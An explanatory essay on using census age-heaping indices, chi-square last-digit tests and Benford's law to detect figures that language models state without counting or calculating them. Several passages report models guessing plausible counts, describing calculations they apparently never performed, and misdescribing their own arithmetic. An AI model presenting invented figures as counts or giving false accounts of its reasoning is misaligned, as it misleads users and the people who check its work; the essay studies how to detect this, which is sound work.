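# Using heaping and digit-preference tests to detect numbers that language models did not compute

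## What is a rhetorically chosen number, and why might its digits reveal it?

A rhetorically chosen number is one that a writer picks for how it sounds or the impression it gives, when the text called for a count or calculation. People often produce such numbers, and demographers and fraud examiners have developed ways to detect them in bulk from their digits. For instance, where many people do not know their exact ages, a census records too many ages ending in 0 and 5. Language models also write many numbers, and the same tests might show when a batch of them did not come from counting.

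Suppose a shop manager pastes 400 customer complaints into a chat and asks how many mention delivery. The model might reply "about 50" or "47". It could have reached either answer by going through the complaints one at a time, or it could have picked a figure that merely sounds plausible, since a few dozen out of 400 is roughly what anyone would expect. The manager would see the same reply either way.

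Researchers have turned this sort of request into a standard test. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) gave models long lists of short items and asked questions such as how many items belonged to each category. Most models scored below 50% once the input reached 128,000 tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one). *No More Free Lunch* (2026) reuses the task, and the prompt it prints includes the instruction "do not guess or approximate". Unlike a spreadsheet, a model can guess instead of counting, and guessing is easy here. To measure what score is possible without reading the items, Bertsch and colleagues built a baseline that answers every "how many" question with the number of items divided by the number of categories. For 59 items in six categories, that gives just under 10, which looks plausible.

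### Where a reported figure can come from

The model may have counted or calculated the figure, in which case it is the result of a process run over the data. The figure can still be wrong, since a program that searches the complaints for the word "delivery" will miss "my parcel never came".

The model may have estimated, say by judging from the first fifty complaints, and told the reader so. Whether it tells the reader matters more than whether the number is round. In *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, Katzir and Ariel (2026) showed people sentences such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and asked whether, according to the speaker, there were 27–33 marbles. Only 10% agreed when the number stood alone, and agreement was no higher for round numbers than for numbers like 32. With "about" in front, 86% agreed. In a second version with looser wording and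 no training phase, agreement for bare numbers rose to 37%, so the size of the gap depends on the set-up, but the results for round and non-round numbers were still similar. Most readers will therefore take a bare "50" as a count. If they read "about 50", they know the figure is approximate but not whether anyone counted, because a person who counted 48 might say the same thing.

A model can also copy a number that somebody else counted, such as the 47 in a line of the file reading "Delivery: 47". It can copy a figure accurately but choose the wrong one. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of one member firm. The group held 2,854,645. Across the three agents they tested, between 67.5% and 81.8% of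 the faulty claims had sound digits or arithmetic but gave a figure that described the wrong thing.

Finally, the model may have invented the figure, with no count, estimate or source behind it. Invention is hard to establish even with all the files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked numbers in research papers written by AI agents against the agents' own result files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. They labelled the rest "not found" but did not treat this as proof of fabrication, since an agent can compute a value and fail to save it.

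These findings limit what a digit test can detect. A number copied from the wrong row is still a real figure with ordinary digits, so the test will pass it. When an agent works from filings or result files, most bad numbers may be of this kind. The complaints case is different because the file has no ready-made total to copy.

An *uncomputed number* is any figure that a model produces without the count, measurement or calculation it implies, whatever the reason. Every rhetorically chosen number is uncomputed, but a model may also write 42 simply because 42 is common in the text it learned from, not to persuade anyone. An uncomputed number can still be right by luck. A labelled estimate is not an uncomputed number, because it implies no count, but an estimate presented as a count is. Digit tests can provide evidence of uncomputed numbers, but they cannot show which ones were chosen rhetorically.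 The more familiar term "numerical hallucination" is even broader. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) uses it to cover miscounts, miscopied numbers, wrong substitutions and fabricated values.

### Rhetoric without intent to deceive

A number is rhetorical when it takes the place of a count and makes an answer look finished, even if nobody meant to mislead.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now superseded model. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model internally represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, its answer sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for producing an answer without caring whether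 it is true. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the missing trace is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model never did the calculation.

The same model can also misdescribe a calculation it did perform. When it adds 36 and 59, one internal path works out the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got there, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Asking a model where a number came from therefore can't establish whether the model computed it, which is a reason to look for evidence in the numbers themselves.

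### Round inventions and irregular ones

An invented figure can persuade by being round. "50" sounds like a fair summary from someone who has looked over the whole file and sees no need to be exact. Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, argues that speakers' preference for short expressions and salient values is enough to favour a loose reading of "one hundred", whereas "ninety-seven" sounds exact. Katzir and Ariel's results count against the idea that listeners assume a loose reading by default, though their participants did more readily accept a round number as a reasonable description when the true value was three away. There is less dispute about speakers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises the linguistics: people say 50 when they mean 47, and they use round numbers to signal reduced commitment when they do not know the exact value.

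An irregular figure such as 47 persuades because it seems measured. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in which people played a price-guessing game with advice from an audience, and preferred advisers who said $63 to advisers who said $60. In *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013), people guessed what a shop had paid for a DVD player. Their guesses averaged $8.20 below the shop's price when it was $30, but only $4.70 below when it was $29.75. The difference disappeared when a computer program supplied the price as an average across shops. It is unclear whether the effect would hold for a chat assistant, which is a program that talks like a person.

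Round and irregular numbers also give different impressions of the speaker. Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, had people rate someone who described a journey as taking "forty-nine", "fifty" or "about fifty" minutes. In their second experiment, which used seven-point scales, speakers who said "forty-nine" scored higher than those who said "about fifty" on traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness (5.16 against 4.90), but lower on likeability (4.15 against 4.84). Those who said plain "fifty" did fairly well on both, with 5.06 and 4.60. The differences are small, but they suggest that either a round or an irregular figure may help a speaker who wants to be believed.

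In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) study overprecision, a term from psychology that they define as unwarranted certainty in the accuracy of one's knowledge. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini for ranges that should contain the answer, at confidence levels from 60% to 95%. The width of the ranges was unrelated to the confidence requested. Those models are old, and newer ones may do better.

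Invented round numbers should end in 0 or 5 too often, while invented irregular numbers should do so too rarely, because those endings look rounded. The irregular numbers may also cluster on whichever final digits look most accidental. When the two kinds are mixed, they can hide each other. Suppose 100 answers are all invented, with 20 round ones ending in 0 or 5 and 80 irregular ones that avoid both digits. A fifth of the answers then end in 0 or 5, the same share expected from real counts. Whipple's index, a demographic measure that looks only at 0s and 5s, would not detect the invention, but Myers' blended index, which covers all ten digits, could still detect any clustering among the other eight.

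### Why honest counts have even last digits

Suppose the manager has complaint files from several hundred shops, each with between a handful and several hundred delivery complaints. Whether a count falls in the 40s or the 210s depends on the size of the shop and the quality of its couriers. A few complaints more or less would change the last digit, and nothing about the couriers makes it more likely to be an 8 than a 3.

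Suppose the probabilities of the possible counts rise to a single peak and then fall, and let *p* be the probability of the most likely count. Then the shares of any two last digits differ by at most *p*. For example, values ending in 3 and 8 alternate (3, 8, 13, 18 and so on). Each value is a little more probable than the one before it on the way up, and a little less probable on the way down, so subtracting the total for the 8s from the total for the 3s cancels nearly everything and leaves a difference no larger than *p*. If no single count has more than a 1% chance, every last digit must therefore have between 9% and 11% of the total probability.

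The condition about range matters because a narrow range can rule out some last digits. If every file contains between one and six delivery complaints, no correct count can end in 8. A test therefore needs a *baseline*, the distribution of digits one would expect if every number had actually been computed, and evenly distributed last digits are the right baseline only for some quantities. One solution is to design questions with a known baseline. Shao and colleagues did this with seven kinds of arithmetic task, choosing problems so that the digits 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the true answers. If some digits appeared more often than others in the models' answers, the imbalance had to come from the models.

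A single answer carries little information even with the right baseline. Honest counts end in 0 or 5 one time in five. If invented round numbers always end that way, they are five times as likely as honest counts to have one of those endings. But if one reply in ten is an invented round number and the rest are honest, a reply of "50" is still more likely to be honest, by 9 to 5. A reply of "47" is even weaker evidence. If invented irregular numbers never end in 0 or 5, they are only 1.25 times as likely as honest counts to have some other ending, because four in five honest counts do too.

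Rhetorically chosen numbers are easier to detect in large batches. Among 100 genuine counts, about 20 should end in 0 or 5, with a standard deviation of 4, and 40 or more would do so by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 batches. Among ten genuine counts, about two should end in 0 or 5, but four or more will do so by chance about 12% of the time. A shortage is also hard to detect in a small batch, since about 11% of batches of ten genuine counts will contain no final 0 or 5.

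Even a clear excess of 0s and 5s can result from rounding. A model that counts 48 and writes "50" produces the same number as one that writes "50" without counting.

### What to know about the models

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one and repeats the process. "47" may be one token or a 4 followed by a 7, depending on the model. Any number therefore has a probability before the model writes it, and anyone can compute that probability if the model's files are public. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) did this for models asked to pick a random whole number. He multiplied together the probabilities of the number's tokens and the probability that the model stops after them. Without that last factor, the probability of "1" would include the probability of "17".

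*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the software picks a token. If two tokens stand at 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they move to about 69% and 31% at 0.5, and to about 55% and 45% at 2. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. Repeating a question adds little data when one token has nearly all the probability. One small model in Ansari's set, asked for a number from 1 to 30 and given the opening "Answer:", put practically all of its probability on 17. Repeating that question a hundred times would give a hundred 17s that amount to one observation, so a digit test needs many different questions.

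That model was *instruction-tuned*, meaning that its developers first trained a *base model* to continue text, then trained it further to follow requests. Chat assistants are tuned this way. The extra training can change which numbers a model produces. In all 15 pairs that Ansari compared, the tuned version spread its choices less evenly than the base version did.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. If the product displays that reasoning, a reader can check any complaint-by-complaint tally in it. But a long tally can use up the model's output allowance. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, gave no answer in 56.3% of the Oolong attempts that Bertsch and colleagues sampled, and they suspect that it ran out of allowance while labelling items one by one. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee a correct count. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in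 Language Models*, found that models abruptly stop counting exactly as lists grow, and that when they miss by a lot, their answers are often round numbers.

With *tool use*, a model can write a short program, run it over the file and report the result. Anyone with the log of that run can check whether a count took place. Digit tests are for numbers that reach the reader without such a log.

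## How do demographers measure heaping?

Census forms also lack a record of how each number was produced. A form may give someone's age as 45 without showing whether the respondent calculated it from a date of birth. Respondents often answer for someone else, such as a roommate or neighbour. If they have to guess an age, they are more likely to say 45 or 50 than 46 or 49, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Age Heaping in the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (DHC)* (2023).

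*Quantifying Quantitative Literacy* (A'Hearn, Baten and Crayen, 2009) describes societies where families kept no record of births and few people ever had to prove their age. People who did not know their age usually gave a plausible figure instead of saying so. Adults mostly chose multiples of five, while children's ages were often even numbers. An age given this way is an uncomputed number, because nobody subtracted a birth year from the current year to get it.

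Statisticians associated with the US census knew about misreported ages by 1900, according to Dartmouth's *Age Heaping in the U.S. Census*. The most widely used measure is named after George Chandler Whipple, an American who wrote about it in 1919. Its calculation appears in the report on India's 1921 census. Robert Myers published an index covering all ten digits in 1940, and Roberto Bachi published another in 1951.

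Historians later used heaping as evidence of how well people handled numbers. A'Hearn and colleagues examined the ages of nearly 650,000 adults in the US censuses of 1850, 1870 and 1900. They found that 29.2% were multiples of five, compared with an expected share of about 20%. People who could read and write were about four percentage points less likely to report such an age, after controlling for sex, age group and the literacy of their birthplace.

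### Whipple's index

Whipple's index compares the number of people who report a multiple of five with the number one would expect if nobody favoured those ages:

Whipple's index = 100 × (people aged 25, 30, 35, … 60) ÷ (one fifth of all people aged 23 to 62)

The range 23 to 62 contains 40 ages, which form eight groups of five, each with a multiple of five in the middle (23 to 27, 28 to 32 and so on). Older ages are usually rarer, but with this grouping a steady decline does not affect the index. For example, if there are 104 people aged 23, and 102, 100, 98 and 96 at the next four ages, the average of the five is 100, which is also the number aged 25. Demographers leave out the young and the very old because their numbers change less steadily from one age to the next.

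An index of 100 means no preference for ages ending in 0 or 5, and 500 means that every reported age ends in one of them. The UN Statistics Division's *Table 3a* gives 100 to 500 as the usual range, but the index falls below 100 if people avoid these digits and reaches 0 if nobody reports an age ending in either. Values below 100 rarely matter for census data, but they could matter for language models, which may invent irregular figures such as 47 as well as round ones.

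The UN Statistics Division's *Table 1c* sorts values of the index into five bands. In *Quality of reported ages*, Rasul, Nasir and colleagues (2025) calculated the index for household surveys in India, Pakistan and Turkey.

| Whipple's index | UN description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 105 | Highly accurate | US census, 2010: 102.2 |
| 105 to 109.9 | Fairly accurate | US census, 2020: 105.9 |
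| 110 to 124.9 | Approximate | Turkey, 2018: 118.8 |
| 125 to 174.9 | Rough | India, 2019–21: 150.4 |
| 175 and above | Very rough | Pakistan, 1990–91: 255.3 |

The 2020 US census also provides good evidence that heaping comes from guessing. Some forms gave an age but no date of birth, as one would expect from somebody who knew neither. The index was 203.0 for the 14.7 million people on those forms and 100.9 for the rest of the household population. The age-only group made up 4.5% of the household population but accounts for nearly all the heaping in the national figure. The Census Bureau thinks the rise in heaping since 2010 came from more answers by neighbours, landlords and other outsiders.

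A’Hearn and colleagues convert the index into a share of people who reported their age correctly. If every guess ends in 0 or 5 and all other ages are right, the share of people who guessed is the index minus 100, divided by 400. For an index of 203.0, that is about 26%. The real share could be higher, since the calculation misses people who guessed other ages, such as 46.

### An example with 200 counts

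Suppose a model reports 200 counts, all between 103 and 502, and the true counts spread evenly enough that each last digit should appear about 20 times. The reported numbers end as follows:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 46 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 34 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| Share (%) | 23 | 7 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 17 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 6 |
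| Difference from 10% | +13 | −3 | −1 | −2.5 | −3.5 | +7 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −4 |

Of the 200 reports, 80 end in 0 or 5, against an expected 40, so Whipple's index is 200. By A'Hearn and colleagues' conversion, that would fit 50 guesses, all ending in 0 or 5, and 150 actual counts, 30 of which end in 0 or 5 by chance.

A simple measure covering all ten digits is half the sum of the absolute differences between each digit's share and 10%. Here the differences add up to 40 percentage points, so the measure is 20. This means that at least 20% of the reports, or 40 of the 200, would need a different last digit to make the shares equal. That is fewer than the 50 guesses because a fifth of the guessed numbers would have ended in 0 or 5 anyway.

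Suppose the model favours irregular endings instead. If the totals for 0 and 7 are swapped, and those for 5 and 3, then 46 reports end in 7 and 34 end in 3. The ten-digit figure is still 20, but Whipple's index drops to 77.5. Someone who looked only for values above 100 would miss a preference just as strong as the original one.

### Myers' blended index

The ten-digit figure is biased when larger values are rarer. If there are fewer people at each older age, a tally of ages 10 to 19 has more people at 10 than at 19, even if everyone reports their age correctly. The same happens in every later ten-year group, so the total for 0 comes out too high and the total for 9 too low.

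Myers' solution is to add up tallies of last digits from ten different starting ages. In *Digit Preference*, Rodríguez applies this to the 1990 population of the Philippines. He counts last digits among people aged 0 to 89, then 1 to 90, and so on up to 9 to 98, and adds the ten tallies to get a "blended" total for each digit. He then converts the totals to percentages, adds up their absolute differences from 10, and halves the sum. The result ranges from 0, when there is no preference, to 90, when every age ends in the same digit.

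A population that falls by one person at each successive age shows why this works. A ten-age span starting at 10 includes ages 10 and 19, and has nine more people at 10 than at 19. A span starting anywhere from 11 to 19 includes ages 19 and 20, and has one more person at 19 than at 20. There are nine such spans, so when all ten spans are added together, the totals for ages ending in 0 and 9 are equal. The same is true of any other pair of digits, provided the decline is linear.

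In the Philippine data, 12.57% of people had an age ending in 0 and 8.92% had one ending in 9. After blending, the shares were 11.28% and 10.19%. The ten-digit figure for the unblended shares is 3.85, while Myers' index, which uses the blended shares, is 1.93, so about half of the apparent digit preference came from the population's age structure.

Demographers can replace ten separate tallies with one weighted count. Every age counts ten times except those near the ends of the range, which get smaller weights. In Rodríguez's example, age 0 counts once, age 1 twice and age 8 nine times, while age 90 counts nine times and age 98 once.

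Some authors leave out the final halving in Myers' index, which doubles the scale, so published values are comparable only if they use the same version. For example, the demographer P. N. Mari Bhat writes that Indian censuses usually had a Whipple's index near 300 and a Myers' index above 60. A Whipple's index of 300 means that 60% of ages end in 0 or 5, which is 40 percentage points more than expected without heaping. A halved Myers' index would then be nearer 40, unless people also crowded onto two or three other digits and almost never used the rest. Bhat's Myers' values are therefore almost certainly unhalved.

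### Bachi's index and the modified Whipple indices

Bachi's index applies Whipple's approach to each digit in turn and adds up the amounts by which the popular digits exceed 10%. It has the same 0 to 90 scale as Myers' index and usually serves the same purpose.

In 1992 the demographer Noumbissi proposed another way to deal with declining populations. His method compares each age with the five ages centred on it. For the digit 7, one multiplies the number of people aged 27, 37, 47 and 57 by five, then divides by the number aged 25 to 29, 35 to 39, 45 to 49 and 55 to 59. A result of 1 means no preference. Spoorenberg (2007), in *La qualité des déclarations par âge*, combined the ten results into a *total modified Whipple index* by adding their distances from 1. The index is 0 with no preference and 16 if all ages end in 0 or 5. For the 200 counts above, the index is about 4.0 when 9 and 0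 are treated as neighbouring digits.

Spoorenberg tested his index on data from India, Morocco and Switzerland and found that it was more sensitive than Whipple's and agreed with Myers'. A’Hearn and colleagues prefer Whipple's index because, in their simulations, it ranked samples by their true amount of heaping more reliably than the measures by Bachi, Myers and the historian Joel Mokyr. The two preferences fit different purposes. A’Hearn and colleagues studied historical adults, who overwhelmingly heaped on multiples of five, so measuring heaping on the other eight digits would have added little.

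Rasul and colleagues argue that Spoorenberg's index exaggerates preferences for 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the 1993 Turkish survey, for example, Noumbissi's method gave 1.31 for the digit 3 and 1.27 for the digit 5, although more people reported ages ending in 5. This happened because they had cut off the data at 23 and 62. The group of ages around 23 was missing 21 and 22, which made the expected number too small. When they restored the missing ages, the value for 3 fell to 1.12, below that for 5. Including two more ages at each end of the data fixes the error.

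Their proposed replacement, the *Robust Modified Whipple Index*, drops the comparison with neighbouring ages. It divides each digit's share by the expected tenth and adds up the ten distances from 1, giving a scale from 0 to 18. This equals the unblended ten-digit figure divided by five, so the 200 counts score 4.0. The index also brings back the problem that Myers solved. In a range that starts at 23, the 3s come first in every group of ten and the 2s come last, so a population that declines with age makes 3 look popular. For the digit 3 in the 1993 Turkish data, the index gives 1.27, against 1.12 from Noumbissi's method with the full range of ages. The index is easy to calculate and works well when the distribution of true values is flat, but Myers' or Spoorenberg's is safer when it slopes.

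### How honest numbers can fail the tests

All these indices assume that the true numbers change smoothly from one value to the next. *Average age ratio method and age heaping in Chinese censuses* (2019) points out that disasters and birth-planning policies made births and deaths in China irregular, which can bias the indices. Suppose there are 1,000 people at every age from 23 to 62, except that a famine left only 400 at each of 29, 30 and 31. If everyone reports their age correctly, Whipple's index is 96.9. Two years later, when the small groups are 31, 32 and 33, the index is 104.7 if everyone still reports correctly and nothing else has changed.

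Counts can also have real peaks. If a wholesaler ships bottles in cases of ten, the number of bottles in an order always ends in 0, so a model that counted them perfectly would get a Whipple's index of 500.

The range must also contain each last digit equally often. With equal numbers of people at every age from 25 to 60, eight of the 36 ages are multiples of five and the index is 111, which the UN would call "approximate". Researchers can shift the range by a multiple of ten years without changing this balance, and *Improving the Measurement of Maternal Mortality* uses ages 13 to 52. *Quality of age data in the Sierra Leone Ebola database*, which applies Whipple's and Myers' indices to patient records, describes the standard range as 23 to 63. Taken literally, that range has 41 ages, and data with equal numbers at every age would score 97.6.

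Small samples cause a different problem, because chance alone can produce a high score. Rasul and colleagues generated ages at random and got a value of 1.08 on their new index from 415 ages, but only 0.09 from 42,030. Chance is enough to explain the higher value, although they describe the smaller sample as being of "moderate" quality and say their index correctly detected an avoidance of the digit 4. Any departure from 10% in a digit's share adds to the index, whichever direction it goes in, so even accurate data score above zero. For *n* accurate reports with evenly distributed last digits, the average score is about 24 divided by the square root of *n*, or 1.2 for 415 reports and 0.12 for 42,030.

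The unblended ten-digit figure behaves the same way, averaging about 8.5 in batches of 200 honest counts, so the example's 20 should be compared with 8.5 rather than 0. Whipple's index averages 100 in honest batches of any size, but with 200 counts its standard deviation is about 14 points, and roughly four honest batches in ten would fall outside the UN's "highly accurate" band.

Whipple's index can also miss bad data. The UN Statistics Division warns that it does not detect problems in figures that somebody has already smoothed. It can also fail if people round their year of birth. In a 2023 census, someone who gives 1980 as an approximate birth year would usually appear as 43, and someone who gives 1975 as 48. If everybody rounded this way, ages would pile up on 3 and 8 and Whipple's index would fall towards 0, but Myers' index would still detect the pattern.

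Heaping could also disappear if a model makes up a round percentage and converts it to a count. If it guesses that 20% of 340 complaints mention delivery, it will report 68. Over many files of different sizes, the last digits of such counts could look ordinary, and none of the indices would detect the guesses.

### Heaping on other bases

People sometimes heap on ages that don't end in 0 or 5. In China's 1990 census, researchers found small but regular peaks among Han Chinese at ages 38, 50, 62 and 74. People of these ages were born in the Year of the Dragon, which recurs every twelve years in the Chinese calendar. It is unclear whether more people were born in those years or more people said they were. Uyghurs and Kazakhs in the same census, who did not use that calendar, heaped strongly on ages ending in 0 and 5.

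Whipple's index is nearly useless for detecting a twelve-year pattern. In 1990, the Dragon ages between 23 and 62 were 26, 38, 50 and 62, and only 50 ends in 0 or 5. If a tenth of people picked one of these ages at random and everyone else reported honestly, the index would rise only to about 102.5. Myers' index would reach about 6, but it would show a preference for 0, 2, 6 and 8, and the reason would not be obvious.

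Dividing each age by 12 and tallying the remainders works better. All the Dragon ages leave a remainder of 2. In a range that spans a multiple of 12 years, 8.3% of ages should leave that remainder without heaping, but 17.5% would under the same assumptions.

Rodríguez applies this approach to reported lengths of breastfeeding in Bangladesh, measured in months. After blending, 63% of the answers were whole years and another 25% were an odd number of half-years, such as 6 or 18 months. Myers' index in base 12 was 70.6, out of a possible 91.7. Rodríguez says other evidence makes it unlikely that this pattern arose because mothers actually weaned their children at exactly one or two years.

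The right base for testing a model's counts will depend on the subject. Guesses about eggs might cluster on multiples of 12, and guesses about computer memory on 64, 128 and 256. Powers of two never end in 0 or 5, so heaping on them would lower Whipple's index.

### Moving from ages to counts

Whipple's age range, 23 to 62, has no special meaning for counts of complaints or parcels. A suitable range for counts would start at a number ending in 3 and finish at one ending in 2, such as 13 to 112 or 103 to 502, so that each multiple of five sits in the middle of a group of five consecutive numbers, as in Whipple's range. The true counts should spread over many values within the range.

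Counts often become rarer with size much faster than ages do. Suppose genuine counts start at 10 and become steadily rarer, with half as many in the twenties as in the teens, half as many in the thirties as in the twenties, and so on. About 13.4% of them will end in 0 and only 7.2% in 9. The unblended ten-digit figure is 8.6, which looks like a clear digit preference. Blending reduces it to 0.8, but not to zero, because Myers' method fully cancels only a straight-line decline and this one is curved.

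A census also describes one population, whereas a model's counts may come from hundreds of unrelated files, so the combined true counts need not form a smooth curve. If the true counts are available, it is simplest to calculate the same index for them and compare. The bottle orders would score 500 in both cases, so their heaping would not be evidence against the model.

Another way to tell a real peak from a preference for certain numbers is to check whether the peak moves. The large generation born after the Second World War shows up as a bulge in US census data, and the bulge moves to older ages with each census. A peak caused by people rounding their age to 30 stays at 30. Similarly, if someone adds seven delivery complaints to each file, a model that counts them should give answers that are seven higher, while a model that guesses may keep answering 50.

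The last digit alone doesn't show how coarsely a model rounds larger numbers. A model might round 347 to 350 or to 300, and both end in 0. Tallying the last two digits can separate these cases, since only 1% of evenly spread counts should end in 00 and another 1% in 50. Last-digit tallies can also obscure a preference for a single number. In *Age Heaping in the United States Census*, Zelnik argued that digit methods were inadequate for finding preferences for individual ages, and he compared each age with its neighbours instead. If a model answers 42 too often, the excess will be much clearer in a tally of whole answers than in the total for the final digit 2, which also includes 12, 22 and 32.

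Some errors do not cause heaping. Rasul and colleagues distinguish heaping from the systematic exaggeration of age, and a person who always adds exactly seven years will not produce heaping. A model that misses exactly seven complaints in every file would also pass a heaping test.

The UN bands also shouldn't be applied to model output, since they describe national populations and a batch of 200 counts is far too small for them. The UN Statistics Division accepts Whipple's index as a fair measure of general reliability because populations that heap their ages usually make other errors in reporting them. Researchers would have to establish that heaping and other errors also go together in models by comparing the models' counts with the true counts.

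## What do last-digit and Benford tests add, and when are they valid?

A heaping index measures how strong a digit preference is, but it doesn't show how often a batch of computed numbers would score as high by chance. Pearson's chi-square test does, because it combines the departures from the expected counts into one statistic whose distribution under chance alone is known.

### The chi-square test for last digits

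For each digit, one takes the difference between the observed and expected numbers, squares it and divides by the expected number. The statistic is the sum over all ten digits:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

In the table of 200 counts in the previous section, 46 reports ended in 0 instead of the expected 20, which adds 26² ÷ 20, or 33.8, to the test statistic. The 34 reports ending in 5 add 9.8 and the other eight digits add 11.4, for a total of 55.0. The ten digit tallies must add up to 200, so only nine can vary freely and the test has nine *degrees of freedom*. If the counts were computed and all ten last digits were equally likely, the statistic would average 9 and exceed 16.9, the usual critical value, in only 5% of batches. It would reach 55.0 or more in about one batch in 80 million.

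The test treats all digits alike, so the version of the table that favoured 7 and 3 would also score 55.0. This makes weak preferences easier to miss. Suppose 52 of the 200 reports end in 0 or 5 instead of the expected 40, with the counts otherwise as even as possible. The ten-digit statistic is only 4.6, which is too low to detect the excess. A test that compares only "0 or 5" with "anything else" gives 4.5, but it detects the excess because it has one degree of freedom and a critical value of 3.8. The analyst has to choose those two digits before looking at the data, since among ten digits some pair will usually look too common by chance.

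Both versions assume that the numbers are independent, but repeated answers to one prompt may not be. A common rule of thumb is to have an expected count of at least five per digit, which means at least 50 numbers for the ten-digit test.

The last-digit test also requires the true last digits to be evenly distributed. In *What the Numbers Say*, Beber and Scacco (2012) simulated numbers from eight kinds of distribution with many different averages and spreads. Last digits were evenly distributed in most cases, but not when the standard deviation was below about 10, when numbers piled up against a fixed maximum, or when many values were very small. They advise against using the test where a large share of the counts have only one or two digits. Their threshold for the standard deviation is cautious for a bell-shaped distribution, where a standard deviation of 5 already gives each last digit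 between 9.8% and 10.2% of the total.

### Significance and size

For the same digit shares, the chi-square statistic grows in proportion to the number of observations. A batch of 50 reports with roughly the same shares as the table would give a statistic of about 14, which is not significant even though the preference is just as strong. In a batch of 100,000, a preference far too weak to matter would be significant.

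Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, proposes measuring the size of a deviation by its *equivalent contamination proportion*. This is the share of numbers in an honest data set of the same size that would have to be replaced with bad ones for the average statistic to equal the observed one. He works it out for Benford's law but says it can be adapted to last digits. If the bad numbers all end in 0 or 5, half in each, the table's 55.0 corresponds to about 24% bad numbers, close to the quarter that A'Hearn and colleagues' conversion gave. The same 55.0 from 100,000 numbers corresponds to about 1%.

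A batch can also contain many invented numbers and still give a non-significant result. By the same calculation, about 10% of the numbers in a batch of 200 would have to be invented before the average statistic reached 16.9, so a batch with 5% invented counts would usually pass.

### Benford's law

Benford's law concerns the other end of the number. In many collections of data, the probability that a number begins with the digit *d* is

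P(*d*) = log10(1 + 1/*d*)

The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881, because the early pages of books of logarithms were more worn than the later ones. The physicist Frank Benford documented it in 1938 with more than 20,000 numbers from 20 sources. Brilliant, a maths-education site, gives two modern examples, shown here as percentages:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
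|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Populations of 3,142 US counties | 30.4 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Areas of 196 countries | 28.6 | 18.9 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 5.6 |

Growth can explain why 1 is the most common first digit. *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) gives the example of a $100 investment that doubles every year. It takes 12 months to grow from $100 to $200, about seven more to reach $300 and five more to reach $400. Growing from $900 to $1,000 takes less than two months, and then the value begins with 1 for another 12 months. Between $100 and $1,000, the value begins with 1 for 30.1% of the time.

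On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies by the same factor, the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10, as does the stretch from 10 to 20 within 10 to 100, and so on. If data are spread smoothly over several factors of ten, a surplus in one stretch tends to make up for a shortage in another, and about 30% of the numbers begin with 1, whether or not they come from a growth process. Last digits even out for much the same reason when counts are spread over many tens. *Scatter and regularity imply Benford's law... and more* (2009) proves that a wide spread and a smooth shape are together enough for rough agreement with the law.

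Data can follow Benford's law exactly while spanning only one order of magnitude, although many accounts require several. *A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law* (Hill, 2020) shows that numbers between 100 and 1,000 follow the law exactly if their logarithms are evenly distributed. If the largest possible value is less than ten times the smallest, exact agreement is impossible, because some sequences of leading digits never occur. A wide span doesn't guarantee agreement. Whole numbers drawn with equal probability from 1 to 999,999 span six orders of magnitude, but each digit from 1 to 9 has an 11.1% chance of coming first. *Fundamental Flaws in Feller's Classical Derivation of Benford's Law* (Berger and Hill, 2010) points out that spreading data more widely doesn't generally bring them closer to the law.

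### Measuring the fit

The chi-square test also works here, with expected counts calculated from Benford's percentages. There are nine possible first digits, so the test has eight degrees of freedom and a critical value of 15.5. The statistic is 6.2 for the counties and 3.7 for the countries, so both pass easily.

Very large sets of real data almost always fail significance tests, because they never match Benford's law perfectly. *Benford's Law* (2013), a study of numbers in textbook exercises, notes that a large data set can fail even when its fit looks better than that of a smaller one that passes. Mark Nigrini, an authority on using the law in auditing, therefore recommended the *mean absolute deviation*, or MAD, which is the average size of the nine differences between the observed and expected first-digit shares. He called a MAD below 0.006 close conformity, 0.006 to 0.012 acceptable,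 0.012 to 0.015 marginally acceptable and anything higher nonconformity.

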